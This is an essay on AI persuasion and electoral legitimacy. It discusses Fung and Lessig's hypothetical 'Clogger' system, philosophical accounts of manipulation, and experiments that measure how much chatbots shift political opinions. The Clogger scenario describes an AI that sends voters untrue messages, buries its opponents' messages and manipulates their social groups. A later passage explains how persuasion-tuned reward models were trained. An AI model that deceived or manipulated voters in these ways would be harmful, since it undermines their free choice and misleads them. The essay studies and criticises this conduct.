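# When AI persuasion makes an election illegitimate even though the votes were counted fairly

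## What a fair count settles and what legitimacy adds

Most election law protects the vote itself, by governing who may cast one, whether it stays secret and whether the totals are right. Legitimacy is the moral standing that entitles an election's winner to govern. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an honest count is enough to confer it, since candidates have always tried to change minds by means other than good arguments. AI language models, programs that converse in ordinary language, make the disagreement more pressing because a campaign can use one to hold a separate private conversation with each of millions of voters. In a related case in 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election although a recount had just confirmed the result.

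### The Clogger scenario

In *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (2023), the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, both at Harvard, imagined a "political campaign in a black box" called Clogger. They published the essay about two weeks after a US senator asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether language models could induce voters to behave in particular ways. A campaign would buy Clogger's services, and Clogger's only objective would be to maximise the chance that the campaign's candidate wins. Social media companies already use AI to keep people on their sites, and Clogger would use it to influence how people vote.

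Fung and Lessig thought it would improve on existing political targeting in three respects. A language model would write texts, emails and posts for one particular person, in effectively unlimited supply, where an advertiser places a fairly small number of ads. Clogger would also use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program acts, gets feedback on what worked and adjusts, so that its messages would become steadily better at changing votes. And it would take each voter's replies into account, so that the exchange became something like a conversation lasting the whole campaign. (Fung and Lessig do not go into where the feedback would come from. Ballots are secret, so Clogger could never see whether a message had changed a vote, and would have to learn from substitutes such as what people tell it they intend to do.)

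Clogger might also use nonpolitical messages. It could send an opponent's likely supporters material about sport or entertainment to bury the political messages they receive, or time advertisements for incontinence products to coincide with the opponent's messaging. It might manipulate people's social media groups so that their family and neighbours seem to support its candidate. Its messages need not be true, because accuracy is not part of its objective. Nobody can find out what strategies it uses, because it is a black box.

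Fung and Lessig conclude that an election won this way "would no longer be democratic", even though the speeches, the voting and the counting had all taken place. They argue that the winning content would have come from an AI with no political ideas of its own, and so "a machine would have won the election rather than a person." The new president might carry out the party's programme, which may have had little to do with why people voted as they did, or might follow no programme and do whatever the machine predicts will secure re-election. In both cases, they say, the AI has manipulated the voters, who have not chosen freely.

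These complaints are not equally strong. The one about who wrote the winning content also applies to human consultants who would work for either party. Their messages have no political ideas behind them either, yet few people think that hiring such a consultant voids an election. The gap between votes and policy also exists without AI, since people vote out of habit or because they like a candidate's manner, and the winner still takes office. The charge of manipulation looks more serious, but it depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which philosophers disagree about.

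### The Clogger election

Suppose that ten million people vote in a presidential election and every ballot is counted correctly. Everyone is free to speak, publish and organise, and both candidates have the same legal rights. One campaign uses an AI persuader, a system set up to change how people vote, and its candidate wins by 51% to 49%. Call this the Clogger election.

The winner has 5.1 million votes and the loser 4.9 million, so the loser would have won if slightly more than 100,000 of the winner's voters, about 1% of all voters, had switched. Whether a persuader could move that many is an empirical question, and Fung and Lessig did not assume that any one message would have much effect. They proposed that campaigns attach a notice to AI-written messages, and their sample notice gave the gain from one message as 0.0002%. Read as percentage points, that is 20 votes if all ten million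 people receive the message once. At that rate, the persuader would have to send every voter about 5,000 messages to gain 100,000 votes, assuming the effects add up. The 0.0002% figure is only an illustration, but the scenario does require either much stronger messages or a great many of them.

Fung and Lessig expected the other side to buy its own machine, which they called Dogger. The Clogger election leaves Dogger out, so that any doubt about the result can be traced to one persuader. It does not specify whether the persuader told the truth, whether voters knew they were talking to a machine, or whether the persuader changed enough votes to decide the outcome, because the election's legitimacy may depend on these facts.

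### What legitimacy is and what it is not

Fabienne Peter's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them, including decisions about candidates for office. Philosophers disagree about what legitimacy gives its holder. Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority creates duties to obey. Arthur Applbaum, in *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom*, thinks this builds too much into the concept. In his view, a legitimate government has the moral power to make and enforce laws, and the people under it are liable to that enforcement, but whether they also have a moral duty to comply is a separate question. They may complain that a law is stupid or unfair, but not that the government lacked the moral power to make it. Applbaum's narrower idea is enough for the Clogger election, because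 the question there is whether the losing side could properly make the second complaint.

Legitimacy in this sense differs from the public's belief in it. Shortly after the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Bush Has Legitimacy, But It's Fragile" over a poll in which 52% of people said he had won legitimately. Applbaum points out that if legitimacy were simply public belief, a three-point shift in opinion would turn a president into a usurper, and a person polled about Bush's legitimacy would have to answer that she could not know until she had seen the results. People can be wrong about legitimacy, as when they accept the rule of a man who, unknown to them, stuffed the ballot boxes. Public belief is an even less reliable guide when an AI has persuaded voters, since software that can move votes before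 polling day can presumably reassure people afterwards. People can also wrongly believe that an election was illegitimate. Pham, Rubel and Castro observe in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* that false claims about voting irregularities convinced many Americans that the 2020 presidential election was illegitimate. Belief may still matter indirectly. Applbaum allows that a government may need some public acceptance to govern effectively, and that effectiveness may be one condition of its right to govern.

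Legal validity is also different from legitimacy. Applbaum gives examples in both directions. An international commission judged NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo illegal but legitimate, while Richard Gephardt, then the leader of the Democrats in the House of Representatives, would call Bush the next president but would not, when pressed, call him the legitimate one. In Austria, the Constitutional Court cancelled the result of the 2016 presidential election, which Alexander Van der Bellen had won against Norbert Hofer. According to the Venice Commission (2025), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the court objected to irregularities in the counting of postal votes and to officials who had passed early information to selected media, but there was no evidence of intentional fraud. Van der Bellen also won the repeat election. The court had good legal grounds, but it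 would be odd to say that Van der Bellen had tried to take power without a right to it. There may be no legal objection to the Clogger election, but that does not settle the moral question either.

Whether a campaign acted wrongly is a separate question from whether the result is legitimate. A campaign that tells a vicious lie to a dozen people has done wrong, but its candidate may still have won legitimately by two million votes. An election can also produce an illegitimate result when nobody is much to blame. Fung and Lessig suggest that consultants might come to see using a tool like Clogger as a professional duty to their client. Applbaum points out that following the best available method for making crème brûlée does not guarantee crème brûlée. In the same way, political actors who followed the best available method may be blameless and still have failed to produce a legitimate result.

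The winner's quality is the remaining possible ground for legitimacy. Applbaum takes his title from Edmund, the illegitimate son in *King Lear*, who argues that he should have the land because his mind and body are as good as his brother's. Arguing that a candidate should hold office because they are better is similar. The argument is coherent, and Applbaum grants that someone could hold that a government is legitimate if and only if it is morally good. But most theorists set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. John Rawls, for instance, held that political institutions can be unjust and still legitimate. Peter separates the two because we usually do not know what justice requires in politics and need a standard we can apply anyway, as she explained to Luc Foisneau in an interview titled *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*. Even if the winner of the Clogger election governed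 superbly, the 4.9 million people who voted for someone else could still ask why this person got the chance instead of their candidate.

### The election, the winner and the regime

People who call "the government" illegitimate may mean different things. Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, notes that the word can apply to a whole state, to particular officials or institutions, or to a single decision. An election is a single decision about who holds office, and it can fail while the regime, the whole constitutional order, remains sound. Austria's 2016 election is close to a model case, because the regime's own court found the defect and its own procedures repaired it.

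A winner's authority usually comes from the election but need not depend on it entirely. Somebody has to pay the police and sign the budget during a dispute, so one could reasonably hold that the winner of a defective election has a provisional right to do these things until a new vote. Authority may also depend on what happens after the election. In *Democratic legitimacy in two steps*, the political theorist Matej Cibik argues that free and fair elections are only the first step towards democratic legitimacy, and that acceptance is an equally important second step.

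Damage to an election's legitimacy can also spread to the political order as a whole. Pham and colleagues speak of a "drag" on the legitimacy of a political order, which suggests a matter of degree, and it is easier to believe that covert influence weakens a regime somewhat than that it destroys one outright. One Clogger election would not make a democracy illegitimate, but a long run of them with no legal means of correction might. A single election is harder to judge, because degrees of legitimacy are of little help when either the winner takes office or there has to be another vote.

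### Fair count and procedural fairness

A fair count is one in which every eligible voter could vote, each vote weighed the same, and the totals are accurate. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to vote, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 25* (1996) requires states to guarantee secrecy, secure the ballot boxes, and have the votes counted in the presence of the candidates or their agents. These protections guard against coercion and theft, but Clogger uses neither. It influences voters before they mark their ballots, so it has no need to see a ballot or touch a ballot box.

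Procedural fairness means a fair count together with equal legal rights to speak, organise, stand for office and vote. People can have these rights equally even when one campaign has far more money, data or computing power than another. By this definition, the Clogger election is procedurally fair.

The UN Human Rights Committee went further than this in the same document. It said that voters should be able to form their opinions independently, free of violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind." Read literally, this is a requirement on how people decide their votes, and a persuader like Clogger could violate it even if every ballot were counted correctly. It is still better to limit procedural fairness to matters that an official could check without knowing anything about what went on in voters' heads. If the definition of a fair procedure included the Committee's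 requirement, the Clogger election would count as unfair, but this would settle by definition whether the way voters were persuaded bears on the winner's right to govern, which is the question in dispute.

### Two sources of legitimacy

Why would a fair procedure confer a right to govern? Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, sorts the possible answers by what they take legitimacy to rest on. She rejects the idea that it rests directly on the facts about what should be done. In her example, the British Parliament blunders into cancelling Brexit through a series of haphazard votes. Suppose this was the right decision, but nobody at the time was in a position to know it. Such an accident could not settle the disagreement between citizens, and legitimacy is meant to settle such disagreements.

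Two sources of legitimacy remain. One is the will of the citizens. On this view, a decision is legitimate because of how well it adjudicates between what different people want, and elections are the obvious means of doing so. The other is responsiveness to justified beliefs about what should be done, so if somebody is in a position to know, a legitimate decision follows that knowledge. Raz's theory is the standard example, since he ties authority to helping people do what they already have reason to do. Peter combines the two sources and puts justified belief first, because citizens can will terrible things. Her example is that separating children from their parents at a border would not become legitimate because enough people wanted it. But she concedes that nobody's knowledge is decisive in most political decisions, and that the legitimacy of those decisions has to depend on the will of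 the citizens. Prendergast disputes her ordering and defends the will as the ground of legitimacy.

The dispute over priority matters less in the Clogger election than one might expect. When choosing between two candidates, informed people nearly always disagree and no expert can settle the matter, so on either view the result draws its force largely from the citizens' will. An accurate count establishes which candidate got more votes, but not whether those votes express the voters' wills. Rawls described citizens as "self-originating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims count simply because they are the ones making them. If a machine produced the preference and the voter only recorded it, it is no longer obvious whose claim the ballot expresses. But everyone's political opinions come partly from others, such as parents, preachers and newspapers, and we count those votes without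 hesitation.

Clogger also bears on the second source, though less directly. It chooses messages without regard to whether they are true, and voters who have absorbed those messages over a campaign may be less able to judge what should be done. In a later book, Peter argues that legitimacy depends partly on how political decision-making responds to evidence, and she worries about elected governments that fail to protect people from climate change. On a view like hers, a campaign that leaves voters worse informed could do harm even if every vote were still, in some sense, the voter's own.

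Cibik reads several leading theories of democracy as holding that a working system of free and fair elections is both necessary and sufficient for a legitimate government. If "free and fair" means procedurally fair, the winner of the Clogger election is legitimate, and complaints about the persuader are complaints about conduct, which call for criticism, regulation or a vote for someone else next time. The alternative is that legitimacy has a further condition, which the Clogger election fails despite meeting every procedural test. Anyone who takes this second position has to say what the condition is and why a right to govern should depend on it. They also have to show that AI persuasion violates it and that ordinary campaigning, with its slogans, flattery and attack advertisements, does not. Otherwise their argument would make nearly every past election winner illegitimate too.

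## What makes an influence manipulative

Fung and Lessig's most serious complaint about Clogger was that it manipulates voters, so manipulation may be what a fair count fails to rule out. But people use the word for very different tactics. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from eight cases he considers clear. In one, a charity keeps quiet about how much of its income goes on salaries. In others, Iago plays on Othello's jealousy, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, and a grown man sulks until his friend gives in. In another, students supposedly trained the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Some of these tactics involve deception, but the sulker's friend knows exactly what is going on.

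A definition wide enough for all of this could also cover most campaigning. Three invented examples show the difficulty. A challenger broadcasts film of a real flood and says, truthfully, that the incumbent voted against repairing the dam. A campaign knowingly spreads a false rumour that its opponent is hiding a fatal illness. Officials loyal to the ruling party print its candidate's name at the top of the ballot paper because they know that some undecided voters pick the first name listed. Most people would probably accept the flood advertisement as hard campaigning and object to the other two, and a good definition ought to explain why.

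### Coercion, deception, nudges and persuasion

Coercion changes a person's options. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who votes for the opposition has attached a penalty to that vote. Joseph Raz held that manipulation leaves the options as they are and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in Noggle, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). By this test none of the three campaign examples is coercive, since everyone can still vote for anyone without penalty.

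The boundary is less clear where the pressure is mild. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is not convinced to take a drug but takes it out of intimidation, because the doctor has made it plain that a refusal would be upsetting. They called this manipulation and placed it between persuasion and coercion. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure belong there too. The secret ballot gives voters some protection from all of these, because other people can't see how they voted.

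The illness rumour is a lie, and lying is the most familiar way to manipulate someone. In one of Noggle's cases, though, Satan tells Christ nothing false, which makes it hard to accept the political theorist Robert Goodin's 1980 argument that manipulation is inherently deceptive. Noggle treats deception as one variety of manipulation and includes deception without any false statement, such as Iago's hints about a misplaced handkerchief. A campaign that buried a damaging story under true but irrelevant news would be doing something similar.

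The ballot order is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a way of presenting a choice that steers people without changing their options or incentives. Their classic example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), observes that people who definitely do not want a pension opt out, so the default changes the outcome only for those who stay enrolled out of inertia. He thinks it does manipulate those people, but usually not wrongfully, because it gives them what they would choose if they had plenty of time to think. The officials who arranged the ballot cannot give this justification for steering voters.

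Officials who put a favoured candidate first on the ballot could say that somebody's name has to come first. Defenders of nudges often argue this way. Noggle answers them with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse his push, just as the need to list the names in some order does not excuse the officials. They could have drawn lots, which would still have given the first name an advantage, but nobody would have chosen which candidate received it.

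The flood advertisement frightens people, but it also gives them a reason, so it is closest to rational persuasion. Noggle notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them. The philosopher Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes officials who want to consolidate their power. They scare the public through a compliant media, then present a bill that serves this purpose as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. The challenger and these officials both use fear, so something else must distinguish them.

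### Bypassing or undercutting reason

According to Gorin, the dominant view is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These include testing beliefs by basic logic, weighing options against one's own values, adjusting to new information and acting on the result. In Allen Wood's version, as Christiano states it, the manipulator undercuts or subverts the operation of these capacities. Sunstein's version is looser and requires only that the influence not sufficiently engage them.

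Manipulation does not seem to require bypassing people's reasoning. In one of Gorin's examples, a candidate who is privately very sceptical about religion quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. He seems to manipulate them, but the tactic succeeds only because they infer that he is like them and take that as grounds for supporting him. The view that manipulation must bypass reasoning is attractive because of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message too brief to notice sends the audience out to buy a drink. That picture is almost certainly an exaggeration. If it were accurate, it would be a clear case of manipulation, and the obvious explanation would be that the viewers' reasoning played no part. But hardly any political tactic works like this.

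Perhaps the sceptical candidate has instead subverted voters' reasoning. Gorin considers several increasingly broad meanings of "subvert". It could mean stirring up a state of mind that interferes with reasoning, as the officials do when they scare the public. That leaves out a doctor who puts a patient off a treatment by saying that 10% of those who receive it die, when the patient would have insisted on it if told that 90% survive. The doctor only exploits a bias the patient already had. So subverting reasoning might mean any process that stops reason from guiding people to do what they have good reason to do. The sceptical candidate, the doctor and the campaign with the illness rumour all subvert reasoning in this sense.

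Gorin gives the example of a candidate called Green, who cares only about global warming and is running solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that, so she asks polling experts which issues voters care about most, takes the popular position on everything except emissions, argues persuasively for those positions and wins. Once in office, she aggressively carries out environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so people who voted for her because of them acted on good reasons. He thinks she still manipulated them, because a manipulator chooses reasons for their effect, and good reasons are sometimes more effective than bad ones.

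This is a serious problem for any definition that looks only at how well the target reasoned. It is less clear that Green manipulates people purely by giving them good reasons, because she also hides something from them. Suppose she had told every audience that emissions were her only real concern and that she had taken her other positions from the polls. Her arguments would be just as sound, and she would have picked them for the same purpose, but it is hard to see how she would have manipulated anyone who then voted for her, so the concealment seems to matter more than the polling. In Gorin's other example, someone also hides their purpose, giving a friend two months of excellent advice to make a later lie believable. Both examples still show that a campaign can manipulate people using only true statements and valid arguments.

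Christiano thinks Sunstein's version is too broad, because people often persuade others with bad reasoning that they don't know is bad, and this is not manipulation. He thinks Wood's version is too narrow, because manipulators often use a weakness in someone's thinking without damaging that thinking.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle's own account avoids some of this by starting from what the manipulator is trying to do. He describes three psychological levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the circumstances and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone away from these ideals. Iago uses at least two of the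 levers. He gets Othello to believe something false, largely by drawing his attention to red herrings, and to feel a jealousy that the facts do not warrant.

The ideals in question are the ones the influencer believes in. Noggle compares this to lying, since a speaker who says something she believes is false is lying even if it later turns out to be true. On this account, the challenger with the flood advertisement is not manipulating anyone if she thinks voters ought to be afraid of the next flood. The officials with the security bill are manipulating people, assuming they know the danger does not justify the alarm. The account also explains Candidate Green, because Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, as in the charity case, and Green presumably knows that her voters would find her real purpose relevant.

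Noggle's account depends heavily on the influencer's sincerity, so its hardest case is a racist who stirs up racial fear and thinks the fear appropriate. Noggle accepts that such a person is not acting manipulatively, and adds that the racist may be worse than a cynic who only pretends to be racist. That is a reasonable judgement of character, but it is less helpful for judging an election, because voters who hear the same speech may react and vote the same way whether or not the speaker means it.

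Manipulation is also hard to identify in practice, as Noggle admits. To tell whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what he expects his own words to do. Noggle concludes that it is better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to blame or punish them for manipulation, but a court reviewing an election would have to decide whether manipulation occurred.

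Pressure is a further problem. In 1996 Noggle explained sulking as making the sulker's wishes seem more important than they are, but a teenager can nag for a new phone without misleading the parent about anything. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* and later in his book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle proposed that manipulation always works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or other faulty state of mind, while pressure gets a person to act against her own judgement of what is best (akrasia), as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works this way. A man whose workmates will shun him unless he displays their candidate's poster may sensibly put it up, since he has to go on working with them, and he seems to have made no mistake.

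### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence. It affects people in a way that "they aren't consciously aware of", as Noggle quotes them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and could not easily become aware of. It typically exploits vulnerabilities in how they decide. The ballot order fits this definition well, as do framing effects like the doctor's. The definition also explains why manipulation seems opposed to reason, since people cannot scrutinise an influence they have not noticed. A voter who realised she had chosen a candidate because the name came first on the ballot would probably think again.

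Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target will almost always notice them. Radim Bělohrad responds that only the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden. This fits Candidate Green but not the teenager, who is obviously trying to get a phone. These cases are not a serious problem for the view when it is applied to elections, because the secret ballot limits this kind of pressure.

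A more worrying problem for elections is that much ordinary influence is partly hidden. Noggle gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which creates an impression but provides almost no evidence of what the person is like from day to day. A candidate in a well-cut suit does the same, and few voters could say how much the suit affected them, but few people would say the candidate has manipulated the electorate. Defenders of the hidden-influence account therefore have to rely mainly on the exploitation of vulnerabilities to identify manipulation, and to explain which habits of mind are vulnerabilities and which are ordinary ways of judging people.

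### Indifference to reasons

Christian Coons and Michael Weber offer a different account, on which, as Christiano states it, A manipulates B by influencing what B believes or does without caring whether B gets there in a justified way. On Michael Klenk's related account, a manipulator uses some tactic to get someone to do something, and disregards whether the tactic reveals reasons the person has for doing it. Pham and colleagues call this "careless influence" and adapt it from individuals to groups. Claudia Mills expressed the thought behind both versions when she wrote that for the manipulator "reasons are tools". That thought gives a simple explanation of Candidate Green, who chose her arguments by polling.

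In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that accounts like Noggle's mistake a side effect of manipulation for its aim. On his view, manipulators want a result, and their methods may lead people to reason badly without their wanting that.

Christiano replies to Coons and Weber that a person can manipulate with regret. For example, a campaign manager might much prefer to win the argument about pensions but, not expecting to, reluctantly spread a rumour about a candidate's illness. She cares whether voters have good reasons, but she still manipulates them. Klenk's account can explain this case because it concerns why she chose the tactic, and she chose the rumour because it would work.

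Christiano's other case is harder to answer. Someone gives a justification that is excellent by his own standards and his listener's, but he would happily have used any other method if he had expected it to work better. Christiano calls him a manipulative person but doubts that he has manipulated anyone. Similarly, the version of Green who tells her audiences everything picks arguments purely for their effect. She would count as a manipulator on a strict reading of the account, although her voters have nothing to complain about. Campaigns routinely test several messages and run whichever moves the most people. If that counts as manipulation, nearly every modern election involves manipulation on all sides, so manipulation cannot be what makes one result legitimate and another not.

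### Knowing use of flawed reasoning

Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that fit every case of manipulation. Cohen reviews the best-known attempts in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) and also suspects that no definition will capture the concept. This may not matter much in practice. Anne Barnhill has suggested that applied ethicists often do better to identify the particular feature that leads people to call something manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

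Christiano does something like this by offering only a sufficient condition, meant to pick out central cases that matter morally. He proposes that A wrongfully manipulates B if A influences B through flawed reasoning and knows that this works because B does not see the flaw or cannot correct it. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw B would have gone in a direction A does not want. The flaw can be a false premise, as in the illness rumour. It can also be fear, anger or pride that interferes with reasoning, or a hasty inference such as guilt by association, which a campaign might encourage by printing its opponent's photograph beside that of a convicted fraudster.

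This condition handles several of the earlier cases well. It applies to the regretful campaign manager, but not to the honest bad reasoner, who is unaware of the flaw, or to the pension default, which usually involves no conflict of purpose. It is doubtful whether it applies to Candidate Green, because Gorin describes her voters as reasoning well, but Christiano can consistently leave her out because he has not claimed to cover every case.

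The weak point is the comparison with what B would have done otherwise. Christiano explains this as the conclusion B would reach with a great deal of time and no flaws in her reasoning. It is easy to guess what most people would conclude about a pension, but a voter torn between lower taxes and better hospitals might settle on either candidate, even with unlimited time. In that case, no fact settles whether the rumour changed the conclusion she would have reached. Undecided voters like her are often the ones a campaign most wants to reach.

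### Manipulation aimed at nobody in particular

Christiano thinks the ordinary concept of manipulation is poorly suited to democracy because it is mainly about the manipulator's motives. It helps people decide whether a friend has treated them badly, but democratic theorists have to ask whether the conditions in which millions of citizens form opinions enable them to avoid manipulation. He therefore adds a concept of "objective" wrongful manipulation.

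In objective manipulation, a person or group starts a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and intends or welcomes the damage to their grasp of the reasons. The process is directed impersonally at many people and succeeds with only a few, which does not matter to the manipulator "as long as the harvest is sufficient". The people it works on must also not be responsible for falling for it. Someone who had every resource to avoid manipulation and was merely reckless or foolish does not count as manipulated.

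Christiano illustrates the probabilities with online book recommendations, where a tiny increase in each person's chance of buying produces ten thousand sales among ten million people. (He gives the increase as .001 percent, but that would produce only a hundred sales; ten thousand requires .1 percent.) The illness rumour could work the same way. Most people who heard it would ignore it, and the campaign would neither know nor care whom it had influenced.

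The condition about responsibility rests on a claim about how people become informed. Following politics takes time, money and energy, and most people reasonably spend little of these on it. In other parts of life, they rely on people who know more. In Christiano's example, a frightened patient who knows little medicine and must decide quickly could easily be exploited by someone selling an expensive treatment. Advice from better-informed people around them and the restraint of doctors usually protect patients. Some citizens have no comparable network in politics. Telling them to find out for themselves is not enough, because people who lack information often do not know that they lack it, so Christiano does not hold them entirely responsible.

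He gives three reasons why democratic theory should care about manipulation. It sets back a person's interest in reaching conclusions that she can justify to herself. It replaces her aims with somebody else's. It also hinders one purpose of democratic discussion, which is to help citizens understand one another's interests. His main concern is political equality, which suffers when some groups regularly manipulate others.

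The concept is less objective than its name suggests, because someone must still start the process and at least welcome its effects. It mostly removes the need for a particular victim. There are still individual victims, however, unlike in the "emergent" manipulation described by Pham and colleagues, which need not consist in manipulating any particular member of the group.

The responsibility condition also means that a campaign can change a vote without objectively manipulating the voter. Suppose the illness rumour persuades both a night cleaner who has no time to check it and a lawyer who could have checked it in five minutes. On Christiano's account, the campaign has objectively manipulated only the cleaner. He allows that the lawyer's case may involve wrongdoing, and that many such cases would harm public deliberation, but he does not think they threaten equality. But both votes count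 towards the result, so a losing candidate asking whether manipulation decided the election has as much reason to ask about the lawyer's vote as about the cleaner's.

### Why manipulation seems wrong, and when it may not be

The usual complaint is that manipulation treats people as things. Noggle thinks it is an affront to people as rational and moral beings because it tries to defeat the aims they have as such beings, such as believing what is true and acting on their best judgement. Massimo Renzo makes the subtler point that manipulators often need their victims to think, and use that thinking for their own ends. The sceptic who quotes Scripture, for example, depends on his audience's ability to draw conclusions.

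Harm is another reason to object to manipulation, but it can't be the only one, since people object even when manipulation benefits them. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines a concern for dignity with an argument from welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices with an outsider's tends to turn out badly. This argument applies only partly to elections, because voters know their own circumstances better than a campaign does but may know less than its advisers about what a tax policy would do.

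Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a distinctive kind of wrong. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some independent right. The ballot-order case could fit her view, since the officials arguably violated a right to impartial administration and used the psychology of undecided voters only as a means. But, as Noggle points out, it is hard to find such a right behind every clearly wrongful case. For example, it is unclear which right the illness rumour infringes apart from the opponent's. If it infringes the voters' right that nobody interfere with their reasoning in this way, her view is no longer very different from the one she rejects.

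Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and argues that manipulation is neither wrong nor bad in itself. Some cases involve no deception, some no exploitation, and some no disrespect for autonomy. He also values it as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when direct argument would make matters worse. This defence is plausible for dinner parties and difficult colleagues, and perhaps for a candidate who relaxes a hostile audience with a joke, but it is weaker where the parties' interests conflict. Christiano describes political persuasion as a mixture of shared and conflicting interests, legitimate when the persuader acknowledges both and manipulative when the persuader hides the potential for conflict.

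Even people who think manipulation is generally wrong allow exceptions. In Noggle's example, an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find out where she has hidden a bomb. Most philosophers would allow this. Some think a moral reason against it remains, so the interrogator should use an equally effective honest method if he has one. Others think the usual presumption against manipulation no longer applies. Marcia Baron thinks the presumption sometimes disappears, and that other considerations can outweigh it when it remains.

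A campaign might claim the same exception if it spread the illness rumour to stop a would-be tyrant. That could justify what the campaigners did, but it would not show that the candidate they helped had the right to govern, because the voters would still have based their decision on a lie.

The five accounts give different verdicts on the three campaign examples and on Candidate Green.

| Account | True flood advertisement | Rumour known to be false | Own candidate first on the ballot | Candidate Green |
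|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or undercutting reason (Wood, Sunstein) | No, unless fear overwhelms judgement | Yes, if a false premise undercuts reasoning | Yes | No |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | No, if the challenger thinks the fear fits the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she thinks her real purpose is relevant to voters |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if hiding a motive is enough |
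| Indifference to reasons (Coons and Weber, Klenk) | Only if the challenger chose it simply because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing use of flawed reasoning (Christiano) | No, unless the challenger relies on fear to distort judgement | Yes, for voters who would otherwise have chosen differently | Yes, for voters who would otherwise have chosen differently | Doubtful |

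## What experiments show about AI and voters' opinions

Several of these verdicts depend on facts about the persuader, such as whether its claims are false and whether people notice what it is doing. Experiments can establish those facts for AI persuaders. They can also measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions, which determines whether the Clogger election is realistic. Researchers usually recruit people online and pay them to talk with a chatbot. They randomly assign some participants a chatbot that argues for a policy or a candidate, then compare the groups' opinions.

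Most of these researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If average agreement is ten points higher among those who talked to the persuasive chatbot, ten people in every hundred did not necessarily change sides, since many may only have become less firmly opposed. Other researchers compare the percentage of people in each group who support a policy, which is closer to counting votes. Published papers often use "percentage points" for both measures, so a 10-point effect in one paper can mean something quite different from a 10-point effect in another.

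### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports one of the largest sets of experiments. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with British adults, and the published version includes 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Participants rated a statement before and after exchanging two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

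Conversations with an AI model changed people's opinions more than a 200-word message from the same model did. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points on the 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes developers made after this initial training, known as post-training, could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size.

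The team then tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Models that the big developers had already post-trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points.

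The reward model is a modest working version of the learning that Fung and Lessig imagined for Clogger. It also suggests how a campaign could train such a system without seeing how people vote. The campaign could pay a few tens of thousands of people to rate their opinions before and after a chat, train on those ratings, and use the trained model on everyone else.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values. The most persuasive strategy, supplying facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation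 was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

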